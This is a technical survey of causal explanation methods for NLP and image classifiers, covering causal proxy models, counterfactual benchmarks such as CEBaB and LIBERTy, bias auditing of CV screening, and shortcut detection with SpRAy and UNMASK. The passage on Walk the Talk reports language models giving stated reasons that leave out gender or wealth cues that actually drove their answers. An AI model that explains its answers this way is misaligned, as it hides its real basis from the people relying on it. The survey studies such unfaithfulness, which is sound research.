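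In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) developed this approach further. With one rewrite per review, their errors for BERT were between 0.42 and 0.47, depending on the model that wrote it. They trained their own BERT and averaged the errors differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable with those for causal proxy models. They consider it a major drawback that a causal proxy model explains only the model it was trained to copy, whereas the same rewritten reviews can be used to test any number of models. A causal proxy model is still faster, since it doesn't have to generate a new text for every explanation.

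### Whether the copy keeps the original's bias

Causal proxy models are trained to match the original model's outputs on both real and changed texts, so a proxy that responded to a change more reasonably than the original would have a higher loss.

For example, Abraham and colleagues measured how much BERT's predicted rating rises when a concept goes from negative to positive. The table compares this with the rise in human readers' ratings.

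| Concept | BERT's prediction (stars) | Human ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.90 | +1.84 |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.98 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.93 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues regard the two columns as well aligned, and the order of the concepts is the same. But BERT seems to give service about 45 per cent more weight than people do, though the exact figure is uncertain because the two averages may cover different sets of reviews. A good causal proxy model of BERT must reproduce BERT's effect of 1.42 stars, because predicting the human figure of 0.98 would make it a worse explanation of BERT, even though its ratings would be closer to people's.

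The copy also starts with the original's weights, so it begins training with every shortcut the original has, including those that involve none of the four concepts. Training might weaken a shortcut by accident, but no part of the loss rewards that.

This argument is based on how the training works. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a copy reproduces a known bias in the original, and CEBaB is about restaurants, not groups of people. The error scores support the argument only partly, because they average distances, which have no sign. An L2 error of 0.45 could come from a copy that overstates the effect of service, one that understates it, or one whose mistakes cancel out over many reviews. An auditor interested in one concept should compare its average effect on the copy with its average effect on the original across a set of edited texts, keeping the plus or minus sign, as with group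 disparities.

The copy may also have flaws of its own. Wu and colleagues took a review that praises friendly waiters and delicious pasta, and looked at which words influence the rating through the service numbers. The most important words included "friendly" and "waiter", as they should, but also "delicious". The copy's training could have caused this mix-up between food and service in these numbers, since the original has no numbers reserved for service.

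The copies perform the original task about as well as the models they imitate. The researchers measured this with macro-F1, the average of a model's scores for identifying each of the five star ratings. BERT scored 0.70, and its hidden-state copy trained on human edits scored 0.69. RoBERTa scored 0.70, and the corresponding copy scored 0.71. Based on these results, Wu and colleagues propose that a causal proxy model "can simply replace" the original.

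Replacing the original model with its copy helps because the explanations then describe the model that makes the decisions. When the hidden-state variant explained its own outputs instead of BERT's, its error fell from 0.45 to 0.38. But, as with the bank's decision tree, replacing the model doesn't reduce an inherited bias. If a company's model marked down CVs from women and the company replaced it with a causal proxy model that has gender among its concepts, the company could see the effect of gender for each applicant, but the women would still get lower scores. Reducing the effect takes a further step, such as setting the concept to "unknown" inside the copy, which Wu and colleagues tried in a small test.

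The company would also have to measure group disparities again, because macro-F1 measures accuracy, and a copy that matches the original's score can still have a larger or smaller gap between men and women.

An outside auditor would have trouble building such a copy. Wu and colleagues call the original a black box, but they start from its weights, which a company that keeps its model secret would not share. An auditor could instead start from a public language model and train it on the original's outputs, but the experiments do not show how well that would work.

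### How sampled texts can distort an effect

A sampled text matches the real review on the labelled concepts but may differ in anything else. Gat and colleagues give style, syntax and length as examples. If one of these unlabelled factors influences the original model and is also correlated with the concept, the copy's estimate of the concept's effect will include that factor's influence.

Consider an invented case. The original adds 0.10 to the probability of a good rating if the service was good and 0.20 if the review is long. Among the real reviews with bad service, 20 per cent are long. Among the sampled reviews with good service, 70 per cent are long, perhaps because satisfied customers write more. The difference is 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of service is

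0.10 + 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.20

This is twice the true effect. If the shares had been reversed, with 70 per cent of the bad-service reviews long and 20 per cent of the good-service ones, the estimate would have been 0.10 + 0.20 × (0.20 − 0.70) = 0, and service would have seemed to have no effect on the original's output.

The estimates for individual reviews are wrong in different directions. A copy that learns the average response will predict the following:

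| Real review | True effect of good service | Copy's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.24 |
| Long | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.20 × (0.70 − 1) = 0.04 |

A user who compared the two explanations might conclude that service affects the original model's output mainly in short reviews, when it has the same effect in short and long ones. Sampling more pairs would not help, because they would have the same difference in length. In a model that screens CVs, the same mistake could make an effect of work experience look like an effect of gender, or hide a real effect of gender.

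The higher error with sampled texts (0.63 against 0.45) is consistent with this kind of distortion but does not prove it, because the two training sets also differ in variety. There are more sampled pairs (74,574 against 19,684), but they combine only 1,755 different reviews, while the human pairs draw on 11,728 texts.

Some of the error in estimates from sampled texts is noise. Gat and colleagues estimated the effects of concepts on BERT by comparing each review directly with other real reviews that had the right concept labels. The error was 0.81 with one such review and 0.68 with the average of ten. Averaging cancels random differences between reviews, but not a difference in length that most of the sampled reviews share.

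Human edits reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Changing a rude waiter to a friendly one hardly affects the length of a review, but removing every mention of the food may shorten it considerably. Abraham and colleagues found that workers often had to make substantial changes to reach their goal.

### Other surrogates that use concepts

A causal proxy model is trained on how the original model responds to changes in its input. Other surrogate models also explain the original in terms of concepts, but they are trained only on its ordinary outputs.

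*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) distils the original into a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its main application is fraud detection for an online retailer, with concepts such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history". A neural network estimates the concepts from the details of a transaction, and the graph combines them to predict the original's fraud score. An expert draws the arrows, or an algorithm infers them from data. To find the effect of a concept, the user sets it to present or absent in the graph and recalculates the score.

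Moreira and colleagues measure fidelity as 100 per cent minus the average absolute difference between the two models' scores. For a neural network that detects fraud, fidelity was 96.6 per cent with fixed arrow strengths and 99.3 per cent with strengths that could vary from case to case. An ordinary distilled network reached 97.9 per cent. The 99.3 per cent result is less impressive because that version uses the original's score as one of its inputs when it sets the arrow strengths.

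Neither figure shows whether the effects in the graph are correct. The training compares the surrogate with the original only on real transactions, without testing whether the original's score would fall by the predicted amount if the device were not suspicious. The method also assumes that the list of concepts is complete. If the original relies on something outside the list, the graph either attributes its influence to the listed concepts or leaves it out.

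Moreira and colleagues write that their surrogate is "prone to copy any learned bias or shortcuts" in the original. They expect users to discover these by analysing the explanations and then to reduce them with other methods. This is reasonable for a bias that involves a listed concept, but their experiments measure fidelity and the accuracy of the concepts and don't test whether anyone finds a bias.

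*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) discovers concepts instead of starting from a list. Its surrogate compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can redraw the image, and a small decision tree predicts the original model's output from these numbers. A person works out what each number means by varying it and looking at the redrawn images. In tests on pictures of three-digit numbers, one discovered concept was the value of the last digit.

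The surrogate's fidelity varied with the task, from 93.6 per cent accuracy for a model that identifies the first digit to 51.6 per cent for one that adds up all three. Pan and colleagues then trained the surrogate further on extra images it had generated, which raised the figures to 96.0 and 73.2 per cent. A surrogate that is wrong about a quarter of the time could easily miss or misrepresent a bias. As with the causal graph, the surrogate's training does not test how the original responds when a concept changes in an otherwise identical image.

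### Work from 2025 and 2026

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) recommends causal proxy models for medical statistics but describes them as simpler, inherently interpretable models. The copies that Wu and colleagues trained are as large as the originals and no easier to interpret. They are useful as explanations because they predict how the original responds to a change.

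Related methods from these two years mostly estimate the effects of concepts without training such a copy. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) asks a language model a question, changes one concept in the question and asks again. It then estimates each concept's effect from the two sets of answers, using a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size. This assumption lets it use information from the whole dataset when there are few answers to any one question. It uses the estimates to check the reasons the language model gives for its answers.

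*TimeSAE* (2026) applies causal concept effects and approximate counterfactuals to models of time series, which are measurements taken at successive moments. It includes a proof that the method ranks the effects of different changes correctly as long as the error in the approximate counterfactuals stays within a limit. The limit matters because a systematic difference in length, as in the example of long reviews, could place service above a concept with a larger true effect.

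*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) looks for hidden states in the original model that already carry a causal variable, whereas Wu and colleagues train a copy to have such states. Training a copy cannot distort an explanation based on the original's own states, but such an explanation requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor rarely has.

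## What causal explanations reveal about a suspected bias

An auditor who suspects that a CV-screening model marks down women can begin by comparing its average scores for women and men. A difference would show only a correlation, because women's CVs may describe fewer years of work and the model may be responding only to that. Causal methods, such as the causal proxy models of Wu and colleagues, instead estimate how the score would change if the applicant's gender were different.

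### Correlation and effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the average causal concept effect for a concept C that is either present or absent:

effect = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here do(C = 1) means making the concept present in every input, and E is the average output of the original model f. Without the "do", the formula would compare inputs that already have the concept with inputs that don't, and so would measure the correlation the auditor began with.

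Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on pictures of a single bar, red or green, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. They varied how often horizontal and vertical bars were red in the training data. To find the true effect of colour, they recoloured each test bar and recorded how the output changed. They compared this effect with the plain difference in average output between red and green bars and with TCAV, a popular explanation method. TCAV finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, and reports the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise a given output.

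| Share of red among horizontal and vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference in average output | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the 60/40 split, the network ignored colour, yet both correlational measures indicated that it used colour. If horizontal and vertical bars are equally common, 60 per cent of red bars and 40 per cent of green bars are horizontal, so any accurate classifier would produce a difference close to the 0.21 observed. TCAV's score of 0.76 is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because TCAV measures how often a small step towards the colour concept raises the class score, not by how much.

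Photographs are harder to alter than bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. For the bars with the 99/50 split, where the true effect was 0.39, the estimate was 0.44 when the model generated both images of a pair from scratch, but 0.04 when it altered existing images. The second estimate would have made a biased network appear unbiased.

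Changing a text was harder still at the time. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that classifies news articles as positive or negative. If it rates articles about a certain politician as negative, it may have a political bias, or it may be responding to the harsh adjectives journalists use in those articles. Deleting the politician's name doesn't show which explanation is right, because the rest of the article usually reveals who it is about.

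Feder and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself. They trained a second copy of the underlying language model to "forget" the politician, so that nothing could recover the concept from its representation, while preserving control concepts such as the adjectives. They estimated the politician's effect as the difference between the predictions from the original and altered representations. Without the controls, the copy might forget the adjectives too, and the estimate would include their effect as well as the politician's.

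They also applied the method to gender and race in models that classify sentiment and mood. Their summary measure adds up the absolute changes in the output probabilities. If the probabilities go from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to 50, 10 and 40 per cent, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The measure ignores the direction of each change, so it doesn't show which group the model disadvantages. The method requires access to the classifier's training data and its language model, so it suits developers better than outsiders.

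Correlational and causal methods still give conflicting results in recent work. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, studied a network that labels celebrities' faces as attractive or not. For women the network had labelled unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995, the highest of any concept. But when the researchers generated pictures of young women with arched eyebrows added, only 3.4 per cent of the labels changed to attractive, while removing arched eyebrows changed 8.5 per cent.

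### Direct and total effects

Suppose a CV-screening model lowers an applicant's score by 0.02 if the CV contains a female marker, such as a name or pronoun, and by 0.05 for each lost year of experience. Suppose also that, in the assumed causal model, being female means two fewer years of experience. Then

direct effect = −0.02

total effect = −0.02 + 2 × (−0.05) = −0.12

An auditor measures the direct effect of gender by editing only the names and pronouns in each CV, and the total effect by rewriting each man's CV as he would have written it had he been a woman.

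A causal method can estimate the size of each path, but calling either number the model's bias requires a separate judgement about which paths are acceptable. An employer might say that experience matters for the job, so only the 0.02 is unfair. A critic might answer that women lost those years caring for children or being turned away by earlier employers, and that the model penalises them again. Someone who accepted one lost year as a fair reason but not the other would put the bias at 0.07.

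The two effects can even cancel. If the model added 0.10 for a female marker, the total effect would be zero and the average scores would show no disparity, but two CVs that differed only in that marker would still get different scores.

Researchers use the name "causal concept effect" for both direct and total effects. Goyal and colleagues' formula changes one concept and holds the others fixed to measure a direct effect. Toker and colleagues let the change spread to everything that depends on the concept, which gives a total effect. Two auditors of the same model could therefore report −0.02 and −0.12 under the same name.

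Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because direct effects depend on which concepts the analyst lists. If gender is the only concept listed, the whole −0.12 counts as direct. Adding experience reduces the direct effect to −0.02, and adding names and pronouns as separate concepts reduces it to zero, but the total effect stays at −0.12. In their experiment, adding makeup to pictures of young women changed 35.3 per cent of the "unattractive" labels when nothing else changed, and 41.0 per cent when makeup could also alter how the nose and eyebrows looked.

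### Testing explanation methods against known effects

CEBaB's human edits give only approximate effects against which to test an explanation method. In January 2026 Toker and colleagues released LIBERTy, three datasets with known effects, for which they wrote the causal model first and generated the texts from it. Two of the equations for CVs are, in simplified form,

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

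quality = 0.3 × (education + experience + certificates + volunteering) + noise

Each concept has a numerical code, such as 0 for women and 1 for men, and the results are rounded to whole levels. Experience, certificates and volunteering also depend on education. In this artificial world, gender affects quality only through education.

GPT-4o writes each text from the concept values, a few facts about an invented person, and a template for the text's structure. The researchers switch off its random word choice so that the same inputs always give the same text. To create a counterfactual, they change a concept's value, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same person and template.

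| Dataset | Texts | What the model predicts | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Job interviews with nurses | No violence, verbal or physical | 7, including gender, race and age | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Applicants' personal statements | Three levels of quality | 8, including gender, race and age | 998 |

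Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three small ones (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the data and gave two language models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. They compared eight explanation methods of four kinds:

- Rewriting: another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, changes the concept in the text.
- Matching: five methods look for existing texts that resemble the original but have the new value of the concept. They differ in how they measure resemblance.
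- Erasure: a method called LEACE removes from the model's internal representation everything about the concept that a linear classifier could detect.
- Attribution: ConceptShap divides the credit for a model's predictions among concepts, much as SHAP divides an output among features.

One measure of success is the error, which averages the three distances used with CEBaB. The other is order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text. Guessing would score about 0.5. Suppose changing an applicant's gender lowers the probability of the top rating by 4 points and changing education lowers it by 20. A method that estimates drops of 1 and 2 points gets the order right, although it understates both effects.

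| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

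ConceptShap is missing from the table because it ranks concepts for a whole dataset, not for single texts. Its order-faithfulness on that task was 0.33 to 0.45, compared with 0.78 to 0.88 for the best matching method.

Part of the best method's lead comes from using a model similar to the one it explains. It measures similarity with a trained DeBERTa network, and its error was lowest, at 0.16, when the explained model was also DeBERTa. For GPT-4o the error was 0.48, only slightly lower than the 0.52 for matching by concept probabilities. An auditor of a commercial language model should expect results closer to those for GPT-4o.

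Rewriting had beaten matching on restaurant reviews, which Toker and colleagues attribute to CEBaB's reliance on human edits. In LIBERTy, matched texts come from the same artificial world as the originals, so they reflect its equations, but Gemini had no access to those equations when rewriting. If Gemini changes an applicant's gender and leaves their education unchanged, the result is closer to a direct effect, but LIBERTy scores it against the total effect. The instructions may also have slightly increased rewriting's error. In a comparison on the CV data, the instructions the researchers used everywhere else had an error of 0.57, against 0.54 for another version.

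Even good methods can miss a suspected bias. The concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of CVs were experience, education and race. The best matching method replaced race in the top three with age, and rewriting replaced it with socioeconomic status. An auditor who read only the top three concepts in either list would have missed the effect of race.

### How strongly language models respond to demographic concepts

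Toker and colleagues also used their counterfactuals to measure how sensitive each model is to each concept. They added up the absolute changes in the output probabilities, so a sensitivity of 0.4 means that 20 percentage points of probability move from some answers to others. The table compares each sensitivity with the concept's effect on the correct label in the causal model.

| Dataset and concept | Effect on the correct label | Three trained models | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
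|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVs, gender | 0.369 | 0.361–0.432 | 0.283 | 0.208 |
| CVs, race | 0.636 | 0.522–0.742 | 0.374 | 0.417 |
| CVs, age | 0.913 | 0.503–0.613 | 0.397 | 0.355 |
| Violence, gender | 1.271 | 0.743–1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 |
| Violence, race | 0.484 | 0.350–0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 |
| Violence, age | 1.154 | 0.512–1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 |

They conclude that proprietary language models respond much less to demographic concepts, and suggest this is probably because developers train them to avoid bias. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing a model before and after such training.

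The evidence for the conclusion is mixed. In the violence data, GPT-4o, the only proprietary model in the comparison, responded to race more than any other model did, and more than the causal model warrants. Llama-3.1 responded weakly to every concept in those data, including the nurse's department and seniority, so its low figures aren't evidence that it treats demographics differently. In the CV data, GPT-4o was about as insensitive to certificates (0.227) as to gender (0.208). Unlike the three small models, it also hadn't seen the 1,500 training examples that followed the invented equations, so there is little reason to expect it to reproduce an invented effect of age.

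The figure of 0.208 doesn't show that GPT-4o discriminates against women either. It has no sign, so it doesn't give the direction of the effect, and it includes GPT-4o's response to the change in education that comes with the change in gender. Some CVs may not mention gender, since human checkers found only 84.7 per cent of the intended concept values in the CV texts. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details when it writes.

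### What can mislead a causal method

LIBERTy's causal graph is correct by construction, but an auditor of a real model has to assume one. In the example with a total effect of −0.12, suppose the women have less experience only because the employer advertised its senior jobs where few women saw them. An applicant's gender then has no effect on experience, and the total effect is −0.02. The applicants' records could look the same in both cases.

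Bjøru and colleagues drew their graph from correlations in a collection of celebrity photographs and used a language model to set the direction of the arrows. They defend the arrow from gender to smiling as shorthand for social expectations, but acknowledge that the correlation might come from how the photographs were selected. They left out a link between age and gender because they considered it spurious. Another analyst could reasonably have made different choices and got different effects.

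Even with the right graph, the effect for one person can remain uncertain. Bjøru and colleagues estimated how likely a network was to classify a particular young woman as old if she had been old. The probability was between 12.1 and 13.8 per cent across all the causal models that fitted the graph and the data, and zero when the researchers ignored the causal links between concepts. They warn that for unusual cases the range can be 0 to 100 per cent, so two models that fit the same data could give opposite explanations.

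A concept may also be entangled with other information, so that changing it changes other things too. When Bjøru and colleagues generated pictures with grey hair, the network switched from "young" to "old" for 58.0 per cent of the men and 18.1 per cent of the women. The network seems to treat grey hair differently in men and women, but the pictures with grey hair were also of poorer quality, probably because the training data had few examples. The researchers say the poorer quality may have contributed to some of the changes.

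An explanation model that learns from the same data as the original model can pick up the same spurious correlations. For example, if women in a collection of CVs mention part-time work much more often than men, a generator trained on these CVs may add it whenever it writes a woman's CV. As with the long reviews, an auditor whose list of concepts includes gender but not part-time work will then attribute any penalty for part-time work to gender. Bjøru and colleagues recommend a long list of concepts and expert review of the links between them. This works only for concepts that someone thinks to list, so it misses shortcuts that nobody suspects.

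Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on a generator. Changing the thing the model classifies should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random marker should have almost none. In a test with coloured digits, the first effect was 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and the second was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, though they could still be wrong if the generator passes both.

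### Comparing the causes of an answer with the stated reasons

An auditor can use causal effects to check the reasons a language model gives for its own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Katie Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, character and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time.

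They measure a concept's effect by how much the distribution of answers changes:

effect = Σⱼ p′ⱼ log(p′ⱼ / pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability of answer j to the original question and p′ⱼ its probability after the change. For the nurses this gives 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74) = 0.42, where zero would mean no change. They then count how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which for gender was never. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mentions across all the concepts in a question, so a score of 1 means that the model cites concepts in proportion to their influence.

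The main experiments used 30 ambiguous questions designed to elicit social bias. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. On 30 medical exam questions the scores were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.34 for GPT-4o.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, though the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently made them cautious, an effect that the researchers attribute to safety training and that the models'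 explanations left out.

Swapping the two men's wealth also showed that GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich. This bias runs opposite to the usual stereotype, and the model's explanations almost never mentioned wealth. Its faithfulness score on this question was still 0.72, because the explanations did mention the men's behaviour, which had a larger effect. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a hidden bias. Matton and colleagues found hidden social bias more often in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4o, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher overall score. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

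These results also suggest a limit to what LIBERTy can detect. Its gender and race counterfactuals replace one group with another but never remove the information. A model that becomes cautious whenever a text mentions any race could look insensitive to race in such a test.

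## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

A causal method measures the effect of a concept that an auditor has already chosen. For example, if a CV-screening model relies on the file format of the CV, tests for gender, race and age will not reveal this.

Nobody can test every property of a photograph or a text, so researchers looking for unknown shortcuts have to get candidates from the data or from the model's behaviour. They then have to check that the model uses each candidate, because a feature can be correlated with the label without affecting the model. Finally, someone has to decide whether using the feature is legitimate for the task.

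### The negative result of 2022

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether common explanation methods help people find a shortcut when they don't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in three image collections: hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs sorted by breed. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each linked to a single class. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group.

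To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the answer switched to the linked class. They treated a network as faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

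- Attribution methods produce a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the output. The researchers used four, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel over many noisy copies of the image.
- TCAV needs the user to supply a concept, such as the wrist or the hospital tag.
- Influence functions rank the training images by how much each affected a given prediction. To estimate this, the researchers trained a linear student to imitate each network. The student's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

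They compared heatmaps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the range across the four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
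| Faulty and sound networks' maps of images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspected tag but not a suspected blur. The third row measures false alarms, because similar maps make a sound network seem to rely on the signal too. For tagged images, sound networks' maps also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it.

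The second row represents a user who has only images without the signal. A high value means that a faulty network's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reliably warn such a user, although only one of the four methods had a high value for the tag (0.75). The others were below 0.4. However, a user with one network has no sound network to compare it with, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

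TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, but it missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, TCAV's scores for faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions worked only if the user started with an image that contained the signal. ACE, which proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

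In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
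|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for users who don't know the signal in advance. The results in their table are slightly more encouraging, because uninformed users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one. These explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but a neutral rating would not have kept the model out of use.

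Superfluous material in an explanation can also mislead people into supporting a model that discriminates, according to *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026).

### Clustering heatmaps

A user who reads heatmaps one at a time may never see the shortcut. If it occurs in 1 per cent of images, a random sample of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which avoids this problem by comparing the heatmaps of a whole collection of images. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.

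The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and works backward layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share of the output among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's share is 5 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 4, they receive 3 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the output.

SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and calculates the similarity of each pair, for instance as

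sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It then finds the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where S is the table of similarities, D holds the sum of each row on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of clusters.

Suppose two identical heatmaps highlight a horse, and another identical pair highlights a corner of the picture. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1, and the jump after the second indicates two clusters. A person then looks at examples from each cluster and works out which strategy that cluster represents.

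Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. They found four strategies that the classifier used to recognise horses. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

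The researchers had already noticed the tag by reading heatmaps, but they had missed a second shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. Nobody had planted either one. In the second, a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so the network was using it.

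SpRAy needs no list of concepts or shortcut labels, but it needs access to the network's internals and to images in which the shortcut occurs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted it to larger collections by plotting the heatmaps as points on a plane, where a person can look for separate groups. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that a cluster of unusual behaviour may reflect a valid strategy that the model rarely needs rather than a shortcut, so a medical expert often has to judge it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that SpRAy struggles with complex features and very rare groups.

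### Proposing shortcuts in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to propose shortcuts and then test whether a classifier uses them. Their main experiments concern MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

1. Propose. A language model reads batches from 5,000 examples without labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
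2. Test for correlation. The code runs on all the examples. A pattern survives if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. Screen on counter-evidence. Among examples that have the pattern but not the associated label, the researchers count how often the classifier predicts that label anyway. Suppose it answers "contradiction" for 30 per cent of non-contradictory pairs containing "never", and for 10 per cent of pairs without the word. The pattern then goes on to the last step.
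4. Verify. GPT-4o rewrites each text to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the result. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability of the associated label falls significantly and by more than 3 percentage points.

Ten patterns reached the screening stage, including shared words between the sentences and negation in the second one. The last two steps confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. In the pattern that failed for both models, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". The odds of contradiction were ten times higher when this pattern was present, so an auditor who looked only at the data would have reported a shortcut that neither model used.

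Reviews labelled by sentiment served as a control. Words such as "terrible" predict the label because they express the sentiment the task measures. The researchers had enough data to test 13 sentiment patterns, and verification confirmed none of them as shortcuts. This result comes from one model and one training run.

The method needs task labels from step 2 onwards, but no labels for shortcuts or groups. On online comments labelled for toxicity, its patterns recovered six of the eight demographic identities that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". An auditor concerned about gender would still have had to test for gender bias explicitly. A simpler search for words correlated with toxicity recovered none of the eight, because its top ten words were all insults.

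To see whether the patterns were useful, Ravuru and Srivastava used them as group labels for retraining the last layer of BERT. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent in earlier work with hand-labelled groups. With another correction method, groups based on the simple word search reached 69.3 per cent, while groups based on the patterns reached 66.0.

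All the shortcuts in these tests were natural, but those in MNLI are well known. The researchers chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts each uses, and descriptions of those shortcuts may have been in the training data of the language model that proposed the patterns. In an audit of 100 rewrites, six did not keep the correct label. The rewriting also often removes several patterns together, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of any one of them.

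### Probing mistakes in image models

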